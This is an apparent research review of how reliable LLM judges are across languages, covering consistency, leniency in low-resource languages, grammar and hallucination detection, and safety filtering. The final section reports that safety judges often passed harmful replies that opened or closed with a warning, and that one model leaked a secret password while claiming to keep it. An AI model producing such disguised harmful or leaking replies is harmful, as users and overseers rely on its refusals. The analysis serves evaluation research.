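Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model trained specifically to handle many languages. The tests covered 25 languages and five tasks, though no single task covered all 25 languages. In one run the judges marked each answer correct or incorrect, and in another they graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu measured each judge's consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, by treating the judge's verdicts in each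 language as a separate rater.

They report an average kappa of about 0.3, although the figures in their main results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The judges were more consistent than these values suggest. Every answer in the test was the reference answer, so nearly every verdict should have been "correct", which lowers kappa. Raw agreement can be calculated from the published figures. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to questions about a passage, so chance agreement was 0.977² + 0.023², or about 0.955. A kappa of 0.14 then implies that two language versions of an answer got the same verdict 96% of the time. The last column below comes from the same calculation.

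| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, passage questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, passage questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-4o's kappa on summaries was the highest in the study, yet its verdict on the same summary differed between two languages about one time in five. Kappa was high because GPT-4o tended to reject the same summaries in every language. If it rejected a summary in one language, it rejected the same summary in another about 70% of the time. Some of the reference summaries may have been poor, but where they were good, GPT-4o was repeating the same mistake across languages. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern on passage questions. It seldom rejected a right answer, but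 when it did so in one language, it rejected the same answer in another only 16% of the time, so the language probably mattered more than the answer.

Every answer was correct, so this test measures only false alarms. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate ranged from 8% on passage questions to 34% on summaries. Its sensitivity to wrong answers is unknown because, as Fu and Liu explain, matching wrong answers in many languages are hard to obtain.

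Judges' verdicts in European languages usually agreed best with their own English verdicts. On passage questions, kappa between English and Spanish or German was between 0.30 and 0.61. On maths, Llama 3.3's Telugu verdicts had a kappa of just 0.002 with its English ones. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and Aya's multilingual training did not noticeably help.

Model judges can change their verdicts even when an item is translated between two well-resourced languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of 419 English requests, each with two answers, one of which objectively follows the request better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated every item into Chinese and also rewrote it in a mixture of Chinese and English. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash then picked the better answer in each version. Depending on the judge, 11.1%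 to 14.4% of verdicts changed from the English version to the Chinese one, and 10.7% to 12.9% changed from the English version to the mixed one.

For comparison, swapping the order of the two answers changed 12.1% of the English verdicts on average, so changing the language affected these judges' verdicts about as much as changing the order. Translation may also have caused some of the changes between languages, since GPT-4.1 Mini could have corrected an error that made one answer worse. Excluding 19 items that an automatic check flagged as risky lowered both ends of the range, to 9.1% and 13.8%, but the check covered lengths and numbers, not meaning.

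The verdicts that changed more often became wrong than right. GPT-4.1 Mini picked the right answer 77.9% of the time in English and 71.7% in Chinese, with roughly 10% of its verdicts going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Yin also asked the judges to compare a good English answer with its own Chinese translation. They called a tie 82% to 98% of the time, and when they did choose, all four chose the Chinese more often. So the judges are less accurate in Chinese, but this doesn't seem to be because they favour English text.

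Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, examined rankings of whole models rather than verdicts on single answers. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical settings, and GPT-5 mini scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. They reasoned that the judge would probably be the cause if the ranking changed between languages, though they concede that a model might write better Finnish than Estonian. The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency mostly held. For coherence (whether the conversation makes sense as a whole), they report correlations near zero and conclude that the judge's assessments don't transfer between languages.

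Their published averages don't support that conclusion. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 take the top two places for coherence, followed by Llama 3.3 70B, then Mixtral, with Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. The same study does show large shifts between languages in a different test, where GPT-5 mini was used to infer the settings behind each dialogue, such as the industry and the customer's problem. It scored 62% on GPT-4.1 mini's Estonian dialogues and 34% on its Finnish ones, but 36% on Llama 3.3 70B's Estonian dialogues and 62% on its Finnish ones. These shifts could partly reflect differences in the dialogues.

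### Ranking text as speakers do

Native speakers also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. When three Estonian speakers rated 100 of Chung and Freienthal's dialogues, their kappa was only 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency. They found 84% of the dialogues coherent but thought the language stiff. One objected to an agent who introduced himself as "Harald siin", a word-for-word translation of the English "Harald here", where an Estonian would usually say "I am Harald". People can reasonably differ over how much an oddity like that should lower a dialogue's rating.

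The clearest comparison with native speakers comes from Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had three native speakers rate 100 generated texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of the language. The speakers agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.77 (like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Pollux-Judge, M-Prometheus and Saiga, three small open judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored the texts on the same criteria.

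The correlation between judges and speakers was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of the language. With 100 texts, 0.16 is too small to distinguish from zero. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.46 means that judge and speakers put two texts in the same order about 66% of the time, and 0.16 means about 55%, little better than guessing. The texts should have been easy to rank because their quality varied so much. More than two-thirds came from old GPT-2 models that write very bad Bashkir.

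| Model that wrote the text | Grammar, speakers | Grammar, judges | Language, speakers | Language, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.94 | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.12 | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.58 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.81 | 2.75 | 3.04 | 2.36 |
| DistilGPT2 | 1.48 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.56 |
| GPT-2 base | 1.39 | 2.37 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.16 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 2.16 |

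The judges' scores were closer to the middle of the scale than the speakers' were. Across all three criteria, the judges' averages ranged from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. On grammar, the judges scored the worst models about a point too high and the best about right. On correctness of the language, they scored the worst models too high and the best much too low. They also ranked GPT-2 base above YandexGPT on this criterion, although the speakers scored YandexGPT a point and a half higher. A developer who kept only the models that the judges scored above 2.5 for correctness of the language would keep GPT-2 base and drop Phi-3-mini, though speakers clearly preferred Phi-3-mini.

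These judges are far smaller than the ones most developers would choose, so the Bashkir figures probably understate what a leading model could do. But other studies have also found weak correlations. In *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language*, Ponce, Gete and colleagues (2026) translated an English benchmark of response quality into Basque, corrected it by hand, and added a category for grammar and staying in Basque. They also measured agreement among the human raters, because ratings that people can't reproduce are a poor standard for a machine. The ratings from state-of-the-art models correlated fairly poorly with people's ratings and with each other. If judges don't agree with each other, at most one can be close to the speakers, and a developer without Basque raters can't tell which.

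Agreement with human ratings can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared four judges with human ratings in SSA-MTE, a collection of translations involving African languages. The correlations ranged from 0.22 for the judge from the Aya family to 0.46 for the one from the Gemma family, both with the same prompting strategy.

Model judges can agree more closely with human raters when the question is narrower. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to judge whether answers were truthful, and in every language tested, its kappa with human raters was about as high as the raters' kappa with each other. The same approach failed at judging whether answers were informative. Agreement with people was very low for chat-style models, and in many cases the judge flagged no uninformative answers.

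### Scores that are too high

*Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on leniency because it used one judge and one procedure across six languages with very different amounts of available text. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote sentences and short paragraphs, sometimes with a dictionary and human-written examples. Two annotators per language rated the fluency of 810 texts from 1 to 5. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025.

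| Language | Speakers' average | Judge's average | Leniency | Correlation, judge and speakers | Correlation, one speaker and the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.04 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Vietnamese | 4.5 | 4.9 | +0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Javanese | 4.1 | 4.5 | +0.44 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Minangkabau | 3.8 | 4.4 | +0.60 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Acehnese | 3.3 | 3.9 | +0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
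| Hitu | 2.3 | 3.5 | +1.19 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The judge is generally more lenient in lower-resource languages. Native speakers rated the Hitu text 2.6 points lower than the Indonesian, but the judge rated it only 1.4 points lower. Part of the trend arises because the Indonesian text was so close to a perfect 5 that no judge could have overrated it by much. The figure of −0.04 therefore shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised good Indonesian text, but not how strictly it would rate bad Indonesian text.

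The last two columns show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge. The judge agreed with the speakers about as well as they agreed with each other in Javanese, and better than that in Indonesian. Neither result is strong evidence that the judge is good, because nearly all the Indonesian texts scored 5, leaving little to rank, and one of the Javanese annotators spoke a different variety from the one in the dictionary. In Minangkabau and Hitu, the speakers agreed with each other far more than the judge agreed with them. The true gap is probably a little larger, because the judge was compared with the average of two speakers' ratings, which is steadier than one speaker's ratings.

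The judge's errors in Acehnese and Hitu need different corrections. In Acehnese, the judge ranked the texts well but scored them about 0.6 too high, so subtracting 0.6 or raising the cutoff would fix much of the problem. In Hitu, the same subtraction would correct the average but leave the ranking almost random, so a stricter filter would discard more text without much improving the quality of what remained.

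It isn't clear why the judge overrated Hitu. When the models wrote Hitu without examples or a dictionary, 84% of their words were not in the Hitu dictionary. Some of those words may be real Hitu, since the dictionary has only 1,347 entries. But the speakers rated this output below 2, so much of it was probably in another language or none. A judge that handles Hitu poorly might give high scores to fluent text in a related language, though Sinanta and colleagues did not test this.

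*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found an even larger gap when it compared Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge with an Igbo annotator on 1,238 answers from seven models. On two of the criteria, the annotator gave almost every answer zero, for an average of 0.05, while the judge averaged 0.57 and 0.51. The correlations between their scores were 0.28 and 0.24. They gave exactly the same score about 60% of the time, but giving every answer zero would have matched the annotator more than 90% of the time. With only one annotator, some of this gap could come from an unusually strict reader, but probably not all of it.

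*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* cites a study by Hada and colleagues (2024) of GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give high scores when the human raters disagreed with each other, most of all in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet.

Model judges are not always lenient. GPT-5 mini gave Command-R's dialogues an average grammar score of 3.91 in English but only 1.50 in Estonian, so it clearly detected a problem. The judges for Bashkir scored good text too low. But they also overrated bad text, as did the judges for Hitu and Igbo, and that is the dangerous error for a developer filtering training data.

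### Checked in English, used elsewhere

Developers often justify a model judge by pointing to its good record in English. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on English chat answers more than 80% of the time, and later researchers have cited this result for judges in many other languages.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* examined how common this is. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as it stood in November 2025. They found 650 papers that mentioned model judges. Only 49 of these also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work, and 33 actually used a model to evaluate text. The researchers then sorted the 33 by how each one had checked its judge:

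| How the paper checked its judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with human ratings or known answers in at least one language | 23 |
| Tested only its consistency, for example across languages or prompts | 2 |
| Did not evaluate it directly | 8 |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because "at least one language" can mean English alone. Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for example, built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. This tests the judge in the language where people have the least reason to doubt it. It is an easy habit to fall into because rated English data already exists, while someone would have to pay for Italian ratings.

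Three of the eight papers without a direct evaluation used model judges on text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and relied on earlier work about the model's language coverage. Another treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, as the right answers. The third had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score answers in Yorùbá, but no Yorùbá speakers checked the scores. Ten of the 33 papers used only GPT models as judges, so a weakness in that family could affect all ten.

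The survey searched one archive by keyword, so it surely missed some papers. The habit has continued since. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tested judges on translation, summaries, questions and maths in low-resource languages, but its only human ratings outside English were for translation. The paper acknowledges that its other low-resource results have no human validation.

A check in English can also be too easy to be informative. All six of Chung and Freienthal's models scored between 3.91 and 3.99 for grammar in English, and nearly all their English dialogues got top marks for coherence, so a judge that always gave top marks would have looked much the same as a good one. In Estonian, the same models scored between 1.50 and 3.17 for grammar, which is enough variation to test whether the judge ranked them correctly.

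A check in a neighbouring language can mislead in the same way. On a scale that spans four points, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 0.12 points in Indonesian but 1.70 points in Hitu, another language of Indonesia.

### How current these results are

Most of these figures come from judges that are no longer the best available. Fu and Liu's newest judge dates from 2024, and the Bashkir judges were small models that run on a single graphics card. Sinanta and colleagues' judge dates from June 2025, almost a year before Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), one of the models it graded. A developer choosing a judge in December 2026 has much stronger models available, and the correlations above don't measure how well those models agree with native speakers.

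Sinanta and colleagues had speakers rate text written by the three 2025 and 2026 generators, which gives some evidence of how well newer models know these languages. Without examples or a dictionary, the models averaged between 1.6 and 1.8 out of 5 in Hitu, depending on the length of the text, and between 2.6 and 3.1 in Acehnese. With both examples and a dictionary, the Hitu averages rose to between 2.8 and 3.4. Recognising good Hitu may be easier than writing it, so a model could judge Hitu better than it writes it. All three were also the cheaper models in their families, and a larger one may know more Hitu.

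## Do model judges notice text that reads well but is wrong?

A judge that overrates Hitu text by more than a point is probably missing errors in it, but an overall score doesn't show which ones. Fluent text can contain four kinds of error that simple filters seldom catch, and detecting each kind requires different knowledge.

| Error | Example | What a judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grammar | A Fijian sentence about eating a fish has *kana* ("eat") where it needs *kania* ("eat something") | The rules of Fijian, or enough good Fijian text to have absorbed them |
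| Invented or misused word | A Hindi translation turns the company name "Future Shop" into "shop of the future" | The vocabulary, and what the writer meant |
| False fact | A Hindi answer gives Albemarle as the capital of Irion County, which is Mertzon | The fact, or a source to check it against |
| Missed question | Asked why milk goes sour, an answer explains how to store it | Exactly what the question asks |

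The Fijian example comes from *M-GATE*, and the Hindi ones come from *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026). A judge that understands Hindi might catch the false capital using something it learned in English, but nothing it learned in English will help it with *kana*.

### Grammar

Researchers at the language-services company RWS published *M-GATE* in August 2026. It covers 30 languages, from English and Spanish to Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. For each language, three professional linguists wrote sentences meant to fool models, some with an error and some without. A sentence qualified if at least two of five models misjudged it (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1). The other two linguists then checked it, and about 83% of the sentences passed. The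 team picked 50 of these with errors and 50 without, mostly the ones that had fooled the most models.

The models then saw one sentence at a time and answered yes or no to whether it had any grammar or spelling issues. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. When half the sentences are bad, it depends only on the sensitivity $s$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

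$$\text{MCC} = \frac{s-f}{\sqrt{(s+f)(2-s-f)}}$$

Between March and July 2026, the team tested 53 models. Even with each model at its best setting, 29 of them scored at or below zero. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached 0.36. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the sentences with errors, but also 42% of those without.

The same models translated 100 English sentences into each of the other languages and back. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort preserved meaning best, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on the harder half of the sentences, but it scored only 0.18 on checking grammar. Across all the models, the two abilities had a correlation of 0.56, so better translators tended to be better grammar checkers, with many exceptions.

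These scores are less alarming than they look because the sentences aren't typical. The team also tested five models on 541 sentences that had fooled at most one of the screening models.

| Model | MCC, easier sentences | MCC, hardest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
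| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

If misses and false alarms are equally common, an MCC of 0.94 means about 97% of answers are right, and 0.68 means 84%. The team removed every sentence that two or more models got wrong from the easier set, which tilts the results in the models' favour, yet they treat the set as a sample of ordinary errors. A judge's real ability presumably lies between the two columns. The easier set also has only about 18 sentences per language, too few to show whether the high scores hold in Fijian as well as in Finnish.

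The main test can't settle that either, because it uses different sentences for each language. Nearly all the models did no better than guessing in Japanese and Polish, while most beat guessing in Kinyarwanda. Models surely don't know Kinyarwanda better than Japanese, so the Kinyarwanda sentences must have been easier. The benchmark also leaves out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish, although many low-resource languages lack one.

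Models were about 1.2 times as likely to miss an error as to raise a false alarm. That ratio depends on how hard the two sets of sentences were, but the linguists who wrote them also found that, in most languages, it was harder to find a correct sentence that models would flag than an error they would accept.

Letting a model reason before it answered usually helped. GPT-5.4's score rose from −0.16 to 0.07 at high reasoning effort. Grok 4.20's score fell from 0.20 to near zero, although reasoning improved its translations. At default settings, a model's accuracy in one language differed by a median of 22 percentage points between the best and worst of three runs, so a developer who runs a judge once may accept a draft that the same judge would reject on the next run.

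### Why a model can write a language and still judge it badly

A writer can avoid constructions it doesn't know, but a judge has to deal with whatever is in the text. *M-GATE* suggests that judges also miss errors that are common in their training text. Native speakers often make many of the errors in *M-GATE*, so a model that has learned how people write will treat them as normal. Generated data makes this worse if the generator and the judge learned from the same pages.

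The judge may also miss the error because of how it processes the sentence. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) observes that models asked to judge a sentence typically begin by paraphrasing or translating it, which often hides the relevant grammatical feature. The Fijian sentence becomes "We ate the fish that was caught in the morning", which is good English. Return translation has the same problem when it repairs an error.

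Some researchers think that the fault lies in asking at all. They compare a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one and count the model as right if

$$\ln P(\text{correct sentence}) > \ln P(\text{wrong sentence})$$

where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each sentence. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) summarises the debate. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical and found accuracy near chance, with a bias towards "yes". Hu and Levy replied that answering such a question also takes skill at following instructions, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammar. In 2025, Song and colleagues used both methods on the same English sentences and found that chat models knew grammar that they failed to express when asked.

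A bias towards "yes" can't explain the M-GATE results, because models there accepted a sentence by answering "no". Models also often lack the knowledge needed to judge sentences in low-resource languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes a study that compared the probabilities 42 models gave to sentences, instead of asking the models questions. Accuracy was high in well-resourced languages and dropped sharply in low-resource ones, and it rose with the amount of text a language had in Common Crawl.

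Probabilities are not much use for filtering because comparing them requires a correct version of the sentence, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the filter.

### Invented and misused words

A dictionary can catch many invented words without a judge. When Sinanta and colleagues gave their generators examples of Hitu, the share of non-Hitu words fell from 84% to 61%, and when they added a dictionary, it fell to 6%. The second drop may be partly automatic if they checked the words against the same dictionary they had given the generators. Checking against such a small dictionary would also reject many real Hitu words.

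A misused word is still a real word, so detecting the error requires knowledge of how people use it. In one of *M-GATE*'s examples, the Khmer for "I bought two sets of clothes" contains a counting word that doesn't go with clothing. Four of the five screening models accepted it. The Bashkir judges had the same weakness when they scored the correctness of the language. Arabov and Khaybullina attribute this to training mostly on Russian and English, which teaches a judge something about formal grammar but little about natural Bashkir.

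### False facts

A judge can check facts more easily if it has a reliable source to compare them with. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) describes a detector that compares an answer with a Wikipedia article and marks hallucinations, meaning statements that are false or that the article doesn't support. To get test data in 30 languages, the team had GPT-4 write answers to 300 questions in each language and then plant errors, such as wrong names and invented events. GPT-4's record of the errors was the answer key. The team trained the detector, which is built on Llama 3 8B, on about 30,000 examples machine-translated from English.

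For five well-resourced languages, people also marked the errors. The table gives the detector's sensitivity, measured word by word, against each set of labels.

| Language | GPT-4's labels | People's labels |
|---|---|---|
| German | 88% | 74% |
| Russian | 86% | 68% |
| Turkish | 84% | 67% |
| Arabic | 75% | 53% |
| Chinese | 66% | 54% |

The detector scores 12 to 21 points higher against GPT-4's labels than against human labels. Some of that gap comes from people disagreeing about where an error begins and ends. But the human labels were not fully independent of GPT-4, since the team admitted only annotators who matched at least 40% of its labels in a trial. The planted errors were also fairly easy to spot. Annotators thought 46.5% of those they marked were unlikely to fool a reader.

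The study provides less evidence on the languages where a judge is most likely to fail. The team had hoped to include Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, but GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data. The study's 30 languages do include Sindhi, Urdu and Basque, but GPT-4 supplied the only labels for those three. Any test built with a model leaves out the languages that the model can't write, so a developer generating data in Hausa still doesn't know how many false statements a judge would catch.

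ul Islam and colleagues then used the detector to estimate how much 11 open models hallucinate. If the detector flags $H$ of $N$ words, a share $p$ of its flags are right, and its sensitivity is $s$, then

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{p \cdot H}{s \cdot N}$$

They found no relation between this rate and the amount of text a language has. Sindhi had the lowest rate, 5.8%, and Hebrew the highest, 16.8%. But the detector's sensitivity in Hebrew was only 33%, so the formula multiplied the Hebrew flags by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. Without the correction, the rates would be about 6.7% for Hebrew and 4.9% for Sindhi. If GPT-4's labels overstate the sensitivity in Sindhi as they do in Arabic, the Sindhi figure is probably too low.

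### Detectors that look inside the model

Datta and colleagues give the best reason for optimism. They asked whether hallucination detectors lose as much accuracy in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu as the models they check. Two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered four-option exam questions and questions about capitals, countries and official languages. The most successful detectors were small networks that predicted whether an answer would be right from the model's internal activity as it began to answer, without reading the answer itself.

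The score for a detector is the AUROC, the chance that it finds a random wrong answer more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 50 and perfection 100. These are the averages for the four models and one type of detector:

| Questions | Accuracy in English | Change in Bengali | AUROC in English | Change in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | −64% | 79 | −6% |
| Countries | 78% | −64% | 84 | −2% |
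| Official languages | 81% | −62% | 83 | −1% |
| Science and maths exams | 61% | −31% | 80 | −18% |
| Humanities exams | 66% | −36% | 79 | −22% |

In the first three rows, the models got much worse in Bengali, but the detector hardly got worse at all. Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is simpler because a detector chooses between two options, while a model writing Bengali chooses each token from a large vocabulary.

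The exam results are less encouraging than they look. A detector scores 50 by guessing, and a model choosing among four options gets 25% right by guessing. Measured from those chance scores, the models lost 58% of their humanities score in Bengali and the detector lost 60%. On capitals, the detector lost only about 16% by the same measure, so the detector's advantage is real for short factual questions.

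A developer would also need answers in the target language that someone had already marked right or wrong, about 2,000 per task in this study. A similar detector trained only on English answers about capitals fell from an AUROC of 80 in English to about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu, which is close to guessing. Looking inside a model requires its weights, so this method won't work on a closed model such as Gemini. Methods that sample several answers and compare them don't need the weights, but they did worse in every language.

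Such a detector mostly picks up signs of uncertainty in the generator, so it may miss a false statement that the generator learned from many bad web pages and repeats with high confidence.

### Answers that miss the question

Much less research covers answers that are true and grammatical but irrelevant. The closest evidence is that GPT-4.1 Mini was less accurate in Chinese than in English when choosing which of two answers better followed a request, and that a Gemma judge trained to spot uninformative answers often flagged none. Neither result comes from a language like Zarma.

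Part of the difficulty is that researchers have no agreed definition of an informative answer, as ul Islam and colleagues note. Some ask only whether it is potentially relevant, others whether it contains enough supporting facts. When ul Islam and colleagues read 60 answers from Aya-23-8B in German and Arabic, about 5% amounted to "I don't know". A fact-checker would pass these answers because they contain no false statements. Datta and colleagues found that models often answered in English when the question was in another language. A language-identification filter can catch that, but it can't check whether a Bengali answer addresses the question.

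### Which way the mistakes go

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, May 2026) found that models' mistakes in Bengali leaned strongly towards misses rather than false alarms. Four models, named only as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, labelled social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the same comments and found 46 hateful ones. Claude labelled 26 comments hateful, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9.

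On average, the models missed about 37 of the 46 harmful comments, or 80%, and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 454 harmless ones, or 1%. They agreed with people on roughly 92% of the comments, barely more than the 91% a model would get by answering "no" every time. They also missed 75% of the 35 sarcastic comments and overused the labels "neutral" and "other".

The instructions encouraged this by saying to choose "other", "neutral" or "no" when in doubt. But the human annotators had the same instructions and found far more hateful comments, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. The count is also small. For a single model that missed 37 of 46, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 89%, which is wide but well above 50%.

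Not all judges lean toward approval. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged more than half of M-GATE's sentences, and the Bashkir judges marked good text down. But a filter with the Bengali models' average error rates would accept 486 of the 500 comments and reduce the hateful share only from 9.2% to 7.6%.

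## Does unsafe text get past automated safety checks?

Filtering alignment data for safety is more complicated than labelling Bengali comments, because the filter usually has to judge from a request and a reply together whether a model should learn to answer that way. The two main tools for this are safety judges, which are general-purpose models with a written policy in their prompt, and moderation classifiers, or guard models, which are trained to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe.

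The filter's task depends on the type of data. In ordinary instruction data, it removes harmful answers. Safety data contains deliberately risky requests, so the filter must check that each reply declines or offers a harmless alternative. In a preference pair, it picks the safer reply, and that choice becomes the label.

A missed example matters because the target model learns to imitate it. In the usual form of training, the developer adjusts the model to raise

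$$\sum_{t} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply. Every token has the same weight, whether or not it is harmful. If a reply has a 20-token warning followed by 180 tokens of harmful instructions, 90% of the terms reward the model for giving the instructions. The model also learns that instructions are what come after a warning.

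Most tests of safety judges use chatbots' replies to risky requests, which have the same form as safety examples. These tests show how much harmful text a filter would accept, but not how much that text would change a model trained on it.

### The safety institutes' joint test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The testing took place in the months up to February 2025, and an earlier version of the report came out that June. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model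 ignore its instructions).

Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered in ten languages. A third model, which the institutes did not name, judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then made the same two judgments.

| Language | Labels on which judge and people differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
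| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

These figures combine disagreements about whether a reply was acceptable with disagreements about whether it counted as a refusal, and only the first kind lets harmful text through. The French annotators agreed with the judge about acceptability 97% of the time, so most of the French disagreement was about refusals.

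The Japanese team published enough detail to separate the two. These are the results for 800 replies to one set of prompts, half from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 | 111 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 | 52 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% | 47% |
| Acceptable replies wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable share before filtering | 20.3% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
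| Unacceptable share after filtering | 11.1% | 4.9% | 7.9% |

The judge missed more than half of the unacceptable replies. Its acceptability ratings still matched people's 93% of the time because most replies were acceptable. The two disagreed about refusals in another 159 replies, and each time people marked a refusal and the judge did not.

The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while labelling, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. The judge's true sensitivity could therefore be lower than 47%. This bias might also explain why the judge flagged none of the 689 acceptable replies, a suspiciously good result.

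### Replies that warn first and then help

Replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content were the most common cause of disagreement, and the judge often accepted them. A harmless example from the French test shows how this can happen. A model told to keep a password secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could say that it was not a certain word, which was in fact the password. The judge quoted the first half of that sentence as evidence that the password was safe.

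A warning at the end of a harmful reply can also get it past the judge. Given a Telugu request for help with a deceptive advertising campaign, one model listed the steps and added a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the reply because of that section. In Farsi, the harmful part was often a detail in an otherwise sensible reply, such as advice to confront a neighbour who was making illegal firearms. The annotator found 21 cases where the English reply was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, mostly because of such details, which the judge overlooked.

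The same judge also missed real refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the reply. Refusals in Farsi often begin with an explanation, because a flat "no" can seem rude. Both mistakes would make sense if the judge's verdicts depended on familiar signs of caution rather than on what the reply gave the user.

The judge did this in English too, so a shortage of text in the language can't be the whole explanation. In English, the category with the most disagreement was privacy, where replies often began with a caution and then supplied the information.

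People did not all apply the same rule either. The annotation guide gave examples of unacceptable replies that put a brief warning before harmful content. But the Cantonese annotator, who tried to follow the guide strictly, accepted a reply explaining how to make fake videos of a public figure because the reply included a disclaimer. The annotator also had to reject replies that gave no harmful steps but lacked an ethical warning, and questioned whether the rule made sense. A developer who gives a judge a rule like that will get a pool full of disclaimers, some attached to harmful instructions.

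### Why the gap does not follow resource level

The six languages with the largest gaps included Japanese, Mandarin and French, but not Kiswahili or Malay. Resource level alone therefore does not predict how far a judge will differ from people. But the low figure for Kiswahili is only weak evidence that the judge understands the language.

The models often answered in a different language from the prompt. In one Japanese test, 62% of the replies were in English. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and neither model often replied entirely in Cantonese. The judge was therefore often assessing English or Mandarin text, whereas a filter for Telugu training data would have to assess Telugu.

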